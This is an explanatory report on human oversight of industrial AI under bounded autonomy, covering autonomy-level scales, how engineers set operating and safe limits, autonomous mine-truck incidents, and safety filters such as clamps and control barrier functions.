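# Human oversight of industrial AI that decides within limits set by people

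## What it means for AI to decide within limits set by people

Automatic control has run industrial plants for generations, and AI systems are now taking over some of the decisions it left to people. In some refineries, chemical works, mines and data centres, an AI system changes temperatures, flows or schedules without a person approving each change. People set limits on these changes, monitor the system and can step in. This arrangement is called bounded autonomy, and the set of limits (which variables the system may change, how far, how fast and under what conditions) is its boundary.

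At the Fadhili gas plant in eastern Saudi Arabia, for example, several AI agents adjust the solvent wash that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, a job that would otherwise fall to an experienced operator. The plant's owner, Aramco, and its supplier, Yokogawa, ran the project jointly. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from the process industry's trade fair, credits the project with cutting solvent and steam use by 15 per cent and electricity use by 5 per cent.

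### One valve and who moves it

One example is the distillation column, a tall steel tower in which a plant separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom. If there is too little steam, light material stays in the bottom product and spoils it. Too much wastes energy, and eventually the rising vapour carries liquid up the tower and the separation fails. An operator or a control system therefore has to keep deciding how far to open the steam valve.

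In an ordinary plant, a control loop sets the valve. A sensor measures the temperature near the bottom of the column, and a controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and moves the valve to close the gap. *Autonomous systems*, an opinion piece by Gamer and Isaksson from the research arm of the automation company ABB, divides such a loop into sensing, analysing and acting. Suppose the setpoint is 120 °C, the reading is 118 °C, and engineers have tuned the controller to open the valve by 1.5 per cent of its travel for each missing degree. The controller opens it by 3 per cent, then keeps opening it a little more for as long as the gap persists. Conventional automatic control does little more than this. The rule is fixed and fast, and it uses one temperature. A distributed control system, the computers that run a plant's many loops, displays them to the operator, who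 watches the process from the control room, changes setpoints and takes over the valve when a loop works badly.

Many plants add a layer of model-based advanced control on top, usually model predictive control. The software holds a mathematical model of how the column responds to steam, feed and pressure. Every minute or so it looks for the series of steam changes that makes this sum, taken over the next hour or two, as small as possible:

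(predicted temperature − setpoint)² + *w* × (change in steam flow)²

The weight *w* discourages jerky moves. The software must also stay within limits that engineers have entered, such as a maximum steam flow. It carries out only the first move of the series, then measures and solves the problem again.

Deciding within limits is older than industrial AI, but AI changes where the decision rule comes from. Engineers build the model inside a predictive controller and can inspect it equation by equation. By contrast, according to ACHEMA, the learning system that ran a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Japan for 35 days developed its strategy from operating data. Such a system can pick up relationships that no engineer wrote down, so nobody has a list of what it has learned.

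### Three ways to share the decision

In advisory mode, the AI system calculates that the column could run on 3 per cent less steam and suggests this on the operator's screen. Management has chosen the goal, perhaps to use the least steam that keeps the product in specification. The operator carries out the suggestion or ignores it, keeps watching the column, and deals with whatever goes wrong. The operator is in the loop, since nothing reaches the valve without a person's approval. How much this protects anyone depends on how much judgment the operator exercises in giving that approval. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of the ways people supervise AI, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that someone whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can work, but they want the designer to justify it for each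 system.

Under bounded autonomy, the same AI system sends its decisions directly to the valve or the valve's controller, which engineers call closed-loop control. People still choose the goal and set the limits. For example, they might let the AI set the steam flow between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour, changing it by no more than 0.2 tonnes an hour in any minute, and only while the column is running steadily. Within those limits the AI acts and the operator supervises, a role known as being "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". If a sensor fails or the feed moves outside the agreed conditions, control returns to the operator and the simpler fallback system that ran the column before. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and valves, shuts the column down if it reaches a dangerous limit.

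A fully autonomous system does not hand control back to people. It runs the column through start-up, upsets and instrument failures, shifts its own operating limits as conditions change, and needs nobody at a screen. People still choose its overriding goals. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021), a survey that drew on about 200 publications, defines such a system as one that achieves its set objectives in uncertain conditions without outside intervention. The system may vary its intermediate goals but not the overriding ones. For example, a fully autonomous column could decide to run hotter, but it could not change the purpose people set for it.

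The choice of goal therefore does little to distinguish the three arrangements, and in two of them the valve moves without human action. They differ in who or what responds when the column does something nobody planned for. A firm that claims full autonomy is claiming that its system can handle such events without people, and a good month of steam savings is weak evidence for that.

### A scale from 0 to 5

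Industry often sorts these arrangements into numbered levels. Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of ministries, companies and unions concerned with digital manufacturing, published a scale of six levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), a white paper from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, reproduces it.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
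|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no autonomy | Keep full control, without assistance |
| 1 | Assists with selected functions | Make all decisions and bear full responsibility |
| 2 | Has partial autonomy in clearly defined areas | Bear full responsibility and set some of the goals |
| 3 | Has limited autonomy in larger areas and warns of problems | Confirm the solutions it recommends, as a fallback |
| 4 | Works autonomously and adapts within defined boundaries | Can supervise, or intervene in emergencies |
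| 5 | Works autonomously in all areas, also alongside other systems and within fluctuating boundaries | Need not be present |

Level 4 is the clearest case of bounded autonomy. When a level 3 system runs into trouble, it raises a warning and waits for a person to confirm the solution, whereas a level 4 system finds and applies a solution itself, provided it stays within the boundary. People "can" supervise at level 4, but it is unclear whether someone must watch the screen or only be reachable. A control room with one operator per column fits the description, as does one with an operator for every twenty. In either case, people must still handle emergencies, which is difficult if they have not been following what the column was doing beforehand.

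At level 5, unlike at level 4, the system's boundaries may fluctuate and people may be absent. These changes don't have to occur together. A remote pumping station can run unattended for months under fixed limits, and people in a control room could supervise a system that changes its own limits. Changing limits are probably the more serious problem for oversight. A supervisor who knows that steam must stay under 12 tonnes an hour can easily spot a breach, but if the system may set today's limit at 13, the supervisor must also judge whether its reasoning is sound.

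*The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) models its scale of autonomy on the six levels of the SAE standard for automated driving. In ABB's version, as Gamer and Isaksson describe it, the important division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a person remains in active control, like the captain of a ship whose autopilot follows a planned route. From level 3, the person has at most a passive role. Their example of level 3 is a mine where machines drill the rock and then charge it with explosives while a remote operator stands by for exceptions. Their example of level 4 is a ship that docks itself. They call level 5 aspirational.

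Some ideas borrowed from self-driving cars fit industrial plants badly. A car has one driver with one job, whereas a plant has control-room operators, field staff, maintenance crews and production planners, and Gamer and colleagues argue that each of their tasks may be at a different level. ARC Advisory Group, the consultancy behind another widely used scale, expects the same of the separate units and lines within one plant. A distillation column might run at level 4 in steady operation and at level 2 during start-up, while a fitter maintains it by hand at level 0. Giving the whole plant a single level would hide these differences, which a supervisor needs to know. Gamer and colleagues also see the gains in a plant coming mostly from yield, quality, energy and safety, rather than from removing the operator, as the driving analogy suggests. The highest level is therefore not automatically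 the right one for a plant.

Automation differs from autonomy, but the shared numbering makes them easy to confuse. A temperature loop that has held 120 °C for twenty years is thoroughly automated, yet a plant full of such loops can still be at level 0 on ABB's scale. Müller and colleagues base the distinction on uncertainty. According to them, automation carries out steps that someone set in advance, while an autonomous system copes with conditions nobody programmed it for. ZVEI makes a similar point in a footnote and adds that the German levels assume the use of AI.

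The plants' own engineers draw the lines elsewhere. WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation, adapted ARC's scale for their members, and Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, in *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, illustrate it with an imaginary chemical producer:

- At level 2, operators watch over traditional process control and intervene when necessary.
- The company adds model predictive control and reaches level 3.
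- It then adds software that recognises whether the plant is starting up, running normally or shutting down, and responds accordingly. That is level 4.
- Level 5 requires control loops that adapt to changing conditions and strategies that keep the plant running when important instruments fail.

Nothing on that list strictly requires AI. Litjens (2024), in *WIB Autonomous Operations*, also separates the levels by how often work comes up, with level 3 concentrating on routine daily to weekly work and level 4 on routine weekly to monthly work. ARC's own level 4, in ACHEMA's summary, is a system that makes certain decisions independently and reports them to people. All three ideas are reasonable, but they may not apply to the same plants.

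Scales that rank automation by level have been criticized for almost as long as they have existed. Müller and colleagues trace these scales to 1978, when the researchers Sheridan and Verplank described levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the whole job and whether to tell the human about it. Later critics, including the US Department of Defense, doubted that the levels were useful. One remedy is to replace the single level with separate scores. National Highways, the body that runs England's motorways, does this in *Autonomy Capability Levels*, a scheme for construction machines that scores observing, understanding, deciding, acting and responsibility separately. A supervisor would want to know if a machine scored high for acting but low for understanding, and a single level would hide that difference.

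### Control and oversight

The scales also don't make clear what the remaining people are there to do. Manheim and Homewood separate two jobs that policy documents often treat as one. Control, in their sense, acts directly on the system before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight is part of management and policy, or takes place after the event, and mostly finds failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one.

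On the distillation column, the cap of 12 tonnes an hour and the operator's manual adjustment of the valve are both control. A monthly review of the AI's decisions is oversight, as is the site manager's ruling on whether the system may run at night. An alarm that flags an odd pattern is also oversight, and it shows how much oversight depends on control, because the alarm prevents nothing until a person or another device moves the valve.

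Manheim and Homewood class an operator's live monitoring as active oversight, which becomes control when the operator intervenes. They admit that the label depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe it as a machine plus an overseer, or as one system with a human in the loop, though the hardware is the same. They insist that the choice still affects how a firm runs the line. That seems right, because if the operator is part of the control system, the firm ought to show that the operator can act in time, just as it would for a valve. If the documents list the operator only as "oversight", the firm may never test this.

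The distinction also explains why bounded autonomy needs both limits and people. Fixed limits are enough on their own when engineers can specify every relevant situation in advance. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injection pump, which works too quickly for human supervision but is simple enough to specify completely. Where the specification has gaps, people have to use their judgement, and they can do so only if they understand the system and have time to intervene before the harm is done. A distillation column responds over minutes or hours, so its operators often have time. When the strategy was derived from operating data, they are more likely to lack understanding than time.

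ACHEMA describes a general shift from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" and notes that people who intervene less and less may lose the experience they need to handle exceptional situations.

### Where industry stands

Two recent figures for industry's progress along these scales are hard to reconcile. In a survey at NAMUR's general meeting in November 2025, most participants put themselves at level 2. In March 2026 the automation supplier Schneider Electric reported that executives in energy and chemicals rated their organisations at 3.52 out of 5 on average.

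The NAMUR figure comes from ACHEMA's report by the journalist Armin Scheuermann. His earlier article, *Autonomous plants in the fast lane* (Scheuermann, 2026), described the result a little differently, putting most companies "somewhere between levels 1 and 2". Neither article gives the question or the number of answers. *NAMUR Annual General Meeting 2025*, an account by KROHNE, a sponsor, puts attendance at around 650 and doesn't mention a poll. None of these accounts rules out a show of hands. Scheuermann reports an explanation for the low level from Olaf Abel of the chemical company BASF, who said that basic automation is often insufficient, and that the investment is high while the savings are not always visible at first glance.

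Schneider Electric's figure is better documented. *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* (2026), a company press release, describes a survey of 400 senior executives in 12 countries, conducted with the polling firm Censuswide. Respondents rated their organisation's current and desired "autonomous maturity" on ARC's levels. The release then divides a rating of 3.52 by 5 and reports the result as "70% autonomy". That percentage does not measure a share of anything, because the levels are ranks, and a plant at level 4 does not hand over twice as many decisions as one at level 2.

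The answers behind the average were also unevenly distributed. Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026), which covers the survey's Indian results, reports that 31 per cent of organisations worldwide and 48 per cent of those in India claimed full autonomy. Automation Magazine reports that the share in the United Kingdom was 8 per cent, the lowest of any country surveyed. If 31 per cent chose level 5, the rest must have averaged about 2.9 for the overall mean to be 3.52. A good part of the gap with NAMUR therefore comes from respondents who claim level 5, where no human intervention is necessary.

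That claim is hard to take literally. Scheuermann, surveying the field a month before the release, wrote that level 5 was still more of a vision in practice. In the same article, he also described a polyester line that AI has controlled at Covestro's Dormagen site since 2024 as one of the first "fully autonomous" batch plants in the world. If a specialist journalist can call full autonomy a vision and also apply the term to an existing line, an executive with one impressive production line can surely choose the highest level in good faith.

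Schneider Electric's own release *Middle East Sets the Pace for Autonomous Operations in Energy Sector* (November 2025) had recently given a different assessment, placing the global energy sector typically at levels 1 or 2 on the same ARC scale. Progress over one winter could not have produced a two-level difference.

The two surveys probably differ for several reasons. NAMUR's meeting draws automation specialists, who know which loops their operators have quietly switched to manual. Schneider Electric asked mainly executives, although Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, says the sample included plant managers. NAMUR also has its roots in the German chemical industry, and Schneider Electric's survey found Europe on the slowest path, behind the Gulf states and Asia. The levels are not defined consistently either. Scheuermann lists semi-autonomous start and stop sequences under level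 2, whereas the hypothetical producer described by Litjens and colleagues reaches level 4 by automating start-up and shutdown. Finally, Schneider Electric sells the equipment that plants use to reach higher levels, which is a reason to treat its headline finding with care but does not prove that the sample was skewed.

The NAMUR answer is thinly documented, but it looks closer to the truth for a typical plant because it agrees with what Schneider Electric wrote about the sector that same month. The plants' own logs would be better evidence, since they could record how many hours an AI system ran in closed loop last month and how often an operator took back control of the valve.

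## How people set the limits

Engineers start setting limits by working out what could go wrong, usually years before anyone proposes letting an AI system control a valve. In the United States, the federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires employers to do this at plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and it accepts several methods. One of the best known, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), examines the plant on paper, one vessel or pipe at a time. The team asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed, or the pressure rose. For each deviation, it records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. The team must include someone who has worked on that particular process and someone who knows the method, and a team must revisit the analysis at least every five years.

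The analysis identifies the variables that need limits. The plant's designers supply the first values, and netzero2050's *Process Safety Management Definitions* explains that later ones come from operating experience. A plant needs two sets of limits. Operating limits mark the range of normal running, and beyond them the operator has to deal with an upset process or a poor product. Safe limits mark the point past which equipment may break and people may get hurt. In an example from Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, a process normally runs between 100 and 120 °C. Outside that range, operators and the control system try to bring the temperature back before it reaches a safe limit. There may be some margin past the safe limit before the worst happens, but often there is none. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives ordinary process control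 the job of keeping the plant within its normal operating limits and automatic protection the job of ending a hazard within the safe limits.

Plants often confuse the two kinds of limits. According to Chemical Processing, auditors find some sites with a single set of "limits" that could be either kind, and others that cite the alarm settings in the distributed control system as their limits, although engineers chose many of those settings for product quality. An AI developer who copies a range from the operator's screen may therefore copy one that has nothing to do with safety.

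### One vessel, four levels

Suppose a vessel holds 100 cubic metres of liquid and feeds a distillation column. Liquid normally enters and leaves at 60 cubic metres an hour, and an AI system adjusts the flow out. Each 1 per cent of level is one cubic metre, so if the outlet valve jams shut, the level rises by 1 per cent a minute.

Engineers set the limits from the top down. The vessel overflows at 100 per cent. An automatic shutdown stops the feed at 90 per cent, which leaves ten minutes for it to take effect. An alarm sounds at 70 per cent, so the operator has 20 minutes to find the jammed valve and do something about it before the shutdown. Only then do the engineers decide what to leave to the AI, and here they let it hold the level anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent. (The low side needs limits too, because the pump would run dry, but the high side is enough for the example.)

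The AI gets a range rather than a single value because the vessel is there to absorb swings in the feed. Suppose the feed alternates hourly between 70 and 50 cubic metres an hour. A range of 45 to 55 per cent has room for the ten extra cubic metres, so the column receives a steady 60. A range of 49 to 51 per cent has room for only two, so the other eight go downstream and the column receives 68 in one hour and 52 in the next. If the column's need for steam rises in proportion to the feed, and the operators leave the steam set for the busy hours, the column uses about 13 per cent more steam than it needs.

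The table compares this with the warning time if the outlet jams when feed is average and the level is at the top of the AI's range.

| AI's range | Flow to the column, m³/h | Time to alarm | Time to shutdown | Time to overflow if the shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49–51% | 52 to 68 | 19 min | 39 min | 49 min |
| 45–55% | 60 | 15 min | 35 min | 45 min |
| 35–65% | 60 | 5 min | 25 min | 35 min |

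In every row, an operator who waits for the alarm has 20 minutes before the shutdown. A wider range gives less time to an operator who is watching the trend and might notice the problem before the alarm. It also leaves little room for an early alert. With the middle range, engineers could add one at 60 per cent to show that the AI has lost control of the level, but with the widest range a level of 60 per cent is normal.

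For this feed, the middle range is the obvious choice. It gives four minutes less warning than the narrowest range but removes the whole swing. Extending the range to 65 per cent would take away another ten minutes of warning, with no benefit unless the swings get bigger or longer, for instance if the feed stays at 70 for three hours.

### What a boundary has to contain

The level range is one entry in a longer list. A full boundary for the vessel might look like this:

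| What people specify | Example for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Variables the AI may change | The flow out of the vessel, and nothing else |
| Ranges | Level 45–55%; outflow 40–80 m³/h |
| Rate of change | Outflow may change by at most 0.5 m³/h in any minute |
| Plant states | Steady running only; no start-up, shutdown or cleaning |
| Data | Two level sensors that agree, and a current reading of the feed |
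| Goals | A steady outflow first, then low pumping cost |
| Who may alter the list | The operator may narrow a range; widening one takes a process engineer and the site manager |

Plant states have their own row because the harm an action does can depend on the state the plant is in. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* gives the example of stopping a machine, which may be harmless during a planned changeover but do great harm during a time-sensitive process. The American rule likewise requires written procedures for each phase of operation, from first start-up to emergency shutdown.

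The data row covers unfamiliar conditions as well as broken sensors. *Autonomous Operations*, a framework from the industrial analyst firm LNS Research, would let the AI act in closed loop only if the plant is inside its safe operating envelope and the AI's training data covered the current conditions. If the conditions are safe but unfamiliar, conventional control or a person should decide. Outside the safe envelope, predictable rules take over however much training the AI has had. So if the vessel's AI was trained on feeds of 40 to 80 cubic metres an hour and the feed climbs to 95, the AI should hand over control even though the level is a safe 50 per cent. Checking whether the training data covered the current conditions is harder than it looks, because a high feed and a cold, thick liquid may each appear a thousand times in the data but never together.

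People disagree about the last row, which covers who may alter the boundary. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that the plant's operations staff should own the thresholds at which an AI hands a decision back. Suppliers want settings that suit many customers, and IT departments care about uptime and security, so neither knows the consequences of a missed warning on a particular line. Panigrahi is a supplier, and this arrangement leaves responsibility with the customer, but his point about knowledge seems right.

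Companies rarely publish lists of these limits. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives Honeywell's account of a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, where an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with little supervision. Ford calls for explicit rules on what an AI may recommend, what it may execute and when people take precedence, but does not give the rules used at Borouge.

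### Which decisions the AI may take

Many AI systems can make decisions that a numerical range does not fit well, such as rescheduling production, ordering parts or switching equipment on and off. Manufacturing Today proposes sorting these decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. Panigrahi uses risk and novelty to divide them into three zones. In the first, the AI proceeds alone with low-risk actions that it has carried out many times. In the second, it pauses for a quick confirmation. In the third, a person reviews the case before anything happens.

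For the vessel, the AI can clearly make small changes in outflow on its own, since they have little effect, another small change can undo them, and the system makes them all day. Sending liquid to a spare tank might need approval, because it ties up the tank and may mix two products that are then expensive to separate. The AI should never move the alarm or the shutdown point. Panigrahi's scheme has no zone for forbidden actions, and it probably needs one. A tired operator can approve a request at three in the morning, but changing a shutdown point ought to require a new hazard analysis, whoever is on shift.

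Whether an action can be reversed depends on time as well as on the action. An AI can close a valve that it opened by mistake, but this helps only if a person or a system detects the mistake before the liquid spills.

Novelty is the most awkward of the three criteria because the AI system often has to measure it itself. Manufacturing Today proposes that a system's authority shrink automatically when its confidence falls or conditions move outside those in which it has been validated. That works if the confidence estimate is reliable. Panigrahi suggests checking whether the cases that the system marks as uncertain are the ones that people later have to correct. He also warns that a threshold that is too strict leads operators to approve requests without reading them, while one that is too loose lets errors build up unnoticed until they appear as scrap or downtime. These ideas are plausible,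 but neither article offers measurements from a plant that has tried such a scheme.

### Boundaries on the ground

In a mine, a map defines much of the boundary for autonomous haul trucks, which carry rock around open pits with no driver in the cab. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. Two companies say 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes of rock (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026).

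Each driverless truck stays inside a fixed zone and follows a path assigned by the control system. Its permission line is the stretch of that path it is currently allowed to drive. Vehicles with drivers may enter the zone under access rules, and they carry equipment that shows their drivers the trucks' paths and makes the trucks keep clear of them. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, then the state's mine-safety regulator, advises mines to separate driverless trucks from other traffic where possible, control every entrance, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. It also advises them to decide who may change the system's settings and to log every change.

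One night in August 2014, a control-room operator told a driverless mine truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round so that it would end up under an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart, which sprays the roads, was coming the other way. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of it and realised too late where the truck was going. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries in the collision. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* concluded that the mine had inadequate procedures for changing and assigning roads in the control system. The code published the following year lists the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the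 risks that mines should consider.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 incident summaries that the regulator published on autonomous trucks between 2010 and 2021. The most common type, with 18 cases, was a manned vehicle crossing a truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. They also describe cases in which people gave the machines the wrong map. In May 2018 someone updated the boundary of an autonomous drill incorrectly, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. It stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill, after workers had called the control room. At another site, light-vehicle drivers were supposed to lock areas electronically before work began there, but some forgot and driverless trucks drove in.

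In a near miss in December 2019, people removed part of the boundary without realising it. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) gives the sequence:

1. A communications trailer failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact with the network and could not resume by themselves, so two operators went out to drive them away.
3. In fact the trucks still had contact. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system had placed a protective bubble around those vehicles.
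4. Staff deactivated the silent vehicles one after another. When the last one went, the bubble went with it.
5. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward, just as the operators were about to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. The trucks had been in "exception mode", a pause that ends when its cause disappears, rather than the suspended mode in which people can safely approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS also noted that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable in the field, and assess the risks wherever staff may override a safety control by hand.

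The 53 summaries give no distances or hours, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them, and they do not show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than driven ones. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite an analysis of BHP's Jimblebar mine which found that the incident rate for haul trucks fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which the mine introduced autonomous trucks. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manual ones. Much of this evidence comes from the companies, but the differences are large.

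### Limits that are obeyed and still wrong

In February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one. The report *Not so autonomous* says the collision is believed to have followed a loss of wi-fi, and quotes the company's figure of 24.7 million kilometres travelled safely. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some communications error did occur. Even if the system worked exactly as its designers intended, the limits they set for it could have been wrong.

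The limits may leave out a variable such as road grip. A month later, at Jimblebar, an empty driverless truck lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one, though nobody was hurt. According to ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines*, the regulator said BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather arrived so suddenly, and issued an improvement notice. BHP had a rule for wet roads, but it depended on a person to notice the rain and impose the limit. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* reports that the code of practice offered only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather. Roads can also be slippery without rain. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count ten incidents of lost traction, including one in 2017 on a ramp that a water cart had apparently soaked, where engineers found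 that the truck had "operated as designed".

The vessel could have the same kind of gap. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom and calculate the liquid's height from it by assuming a certain density. If a new feedstock is 20 per cent lighter, the AI will hold the reading at 55 per cent while the true level is almost 69. In an upset, the vessel will overflow at a reading of 80 per cent, so a shutdown that relies on the same kind of sensor will never trigger.

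Limits that are each reasonable can also be wrong in combination. Louisiana Law Blog describes two vessels, one rated for 250 pounds per square inch and the other for 275. Each has a safe limit somewhat below its rating, but if a pipe connects them, the weaker vessel may set the limit for both. The boundary in the table above has a similar flaw. Suppose the level is at 55 per cent, with 50 cubic metres an hour flowing in and out, and the inflow jumps to 80. The AI may raise the outflow by only 0.5 cubic metres an hour each minute, so it needs an hour to catch up. By then another 15 cubic metres have collected and the level has reached 70 per cent, where the alarm sounds. In this case the AI cannot keep to both the slow rate, which protects the column, and the narrow range, which protects the vessel.

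A third kind of error is a poorly specified goal. The AI's first goal is a steady outflow, which stands in for the real aim, a column that runs cheaply and makes good product. In the short term, any level between 45 and 55 per cent keeps the outflow equally steady. An AI that looks only an hour ahead may therefore leave the level at 55 for a whole shift, whereas an experienced operator would ease it back towards 50 to make room for the next surge. When the surge comes, the AI has no room to absorb it and must pass all of it to the column. Engineers can fix this by adding a small penalty for straying from 50 per cent, but someone has to notice the problem first.

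Finally, a correct boundary can go out of date. If the company installs a larger pump and the feed rises from 60 to 90 cubic metres an hour, a jammed outlet will raise the level by 1.5 per cent a minute. The operator then has a little over 13 minutes between alarm and shutdown instead of 20, even though the limits have not changed. The American rule requires firms to examine the safety effects of such a change before they make it and to update the documents it affects. Chemical Processing advises auditors to check whether anyone has updated the limits. Retraining the AI presumably deserves the same scrutiny as a new pump, since it may change how the system behaves throughout its range.

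Every shift of digging in a mine changes the roads and the working face. Under the code of practice, mines should therefore plan for the risk that the system's map no longer matches the work area, especially when they switch the area from manual to autonomous operation.

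## How the limits are enforced while the AI acts

A written limit has no effect until a program or device checks the AI's request against it. A plant can do this at several points between the AI and the valve. For the vessel described above, where an AI adjusts the outflow to keep the level between 45 and 55 per cent, a request could pass through six layers.

| Layer | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
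|---|---|---|
| Range and rate clamps | The requested outflow and how fast it changes | The software cuts the request to the nearest permitted value |
| Prediction | The level that the request would lead to | The AI drops the request and tries another |
| Safety filter | How quickly the level would approach its limit | The filter makes the smallest correction that will do |
| Local controller's check | The request against limits stored in the plant | The controller refuses or alters it |
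| Fallback control | Whether the AI is still working and the vessel is still easy to rescue | A simple level controller takes over |
| Safety instrumented system | The level on a separate sensor | The system shuts off the feed at 90 per cent |

### Clamps and predictions

Suppose the outflow is 60 cubic metres an hour and the AI requests 30. The range clamp raises the request to the minimum of 40, and the rate clamp then lets the flow fall only to 59.5 in the first minute. The software can guarantee that the request stays within both limits because it doesn't need a model of the vessel to apply them.

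Clamps restrict the AI's actions, but the engineers care about what happens in the vessel. With a steady feed of 60, an AI could lower the outflow to 40 as fast as permitted, leave it there, and raise the level from 50 per cent to the alarm at 70 in 80 minutes without breaking either limit. To prevent this, the software has to predict the level.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane let an AI run the cooling at two sites. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the temperature setpoint of a chiller (a machine that cools water), and 24 limits on observations, such as the water temperature later reported by a sensor. The software could guarantee that the AI's actions stayed within their limits, but it could only predict whether the observations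 would.

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained on the same records from different starting points, predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on the 24 readings over the next 15 minutes. To be cautious, the software shifted each average prediction towards the limit by one standard deviation of the ten predictions, and discarded the combination if the result broke the limit. On the vessel, a request with a predicted peak of 54 per cent would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5 percentage points and fail if it were 1.5 percentage points. The software usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

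The standard deviation only measures how much the ten networks' predictions differ, and all ten can make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found that their early models' predictions often did not depend on the AI's actions at all. The sites' rule-based controllers had made many of the same choices day after day, so a network could fit the old data well without learning what those choices did. Such a model predicts the same outcome for every request, so it cannot distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what cooling engineers expected. They then chose the model's inputs by hand and trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control.

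### The barrier condition

A safety filter takes the one request that the AI has chosen and, in the standard version that *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. That condition often comes from a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. For the vessel's upper limit, *h* can simply be the distance to the limit, 55 minus the level. At each step the filter checks that

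*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, chosen by the engineers. In other words, one step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the guarantee: a system that starts within the limits and meets the condition at every step never leaves them.

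Suppose the level is 50 per cent, γ is 0.2 and the AI makes a decision every half hour. Then *h*(now) is 5 and *h*(next) must be at least 4, so the level may rise by at most 1 point. The AI asks to close the outlet valve by 4 per cent of its travel. If each per cent cuts the outflow by one cubic metre an hour and the feed stays at 60, this adds two cubic metres in half an hour, or 2 points. The filter therefore passes only 2 per cent. (The sum ignores the few minutes over which the rate clamp would spread the move.)

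If the AI keeps trying to raise the level, the filter lets it rise to 51, 51.8, 52.4 and 53.0 per cent, in ever smaller steps that never reach 55. With γ at 0.5, the filter would have allowed a rise of 2.5 points and passed the original request unchanged. With γ at 1, it would let the level reach the limit in a single step. A smaller γ restricts the AI more but leaves more time to correct an error.

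Other filters predict several steps ahead. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes one for antibody production. The filter changes the controller's signal only when it predicts a violation within its horizon. It also keeps a safety margin, and a second program learns how wide to make it. The paper assumes, without proof, that the filter's corrections are small enough for the process to remain stable.

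### What the guarantee depends on

The barrier condition limits the level used in the filter's calculation, which may differ from the level in the vessel. Suppose the sensor reads 3 points low. When it shows 50 per cent, the true level is 53, which is 2 points below the limit. The filter should then allow a rise of 0.4 points, but it allows 1 point. If the AI keeps commanding larger rises than the filter permits, the true level passes 55 in the third step and eventually approaches 58, while the operator's screen still shows a level within the limit.

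The filter's model of the valve can be wrong too. If a new, larger pump means that each per cent of valve travel changes the flow by 1.5 cubic metres an hour instead of 1, the 2 per cent that the filter allows will raise the level by 1.5 points.

The feed can also change after the filter has made its calculation. A rise from 60 to 62 cubic metres an hour adds another point to the level by the end of the half hour. A cautious filter can reserve a point for this in advance, but at 50 per cent that uses up the entire allowance. Above 50 per cent the AI has to plan to lower the level, so it cannot hold the level steady in the upper half of its range. With γ at 0.5, it could hold the level at up to 53 per cent.

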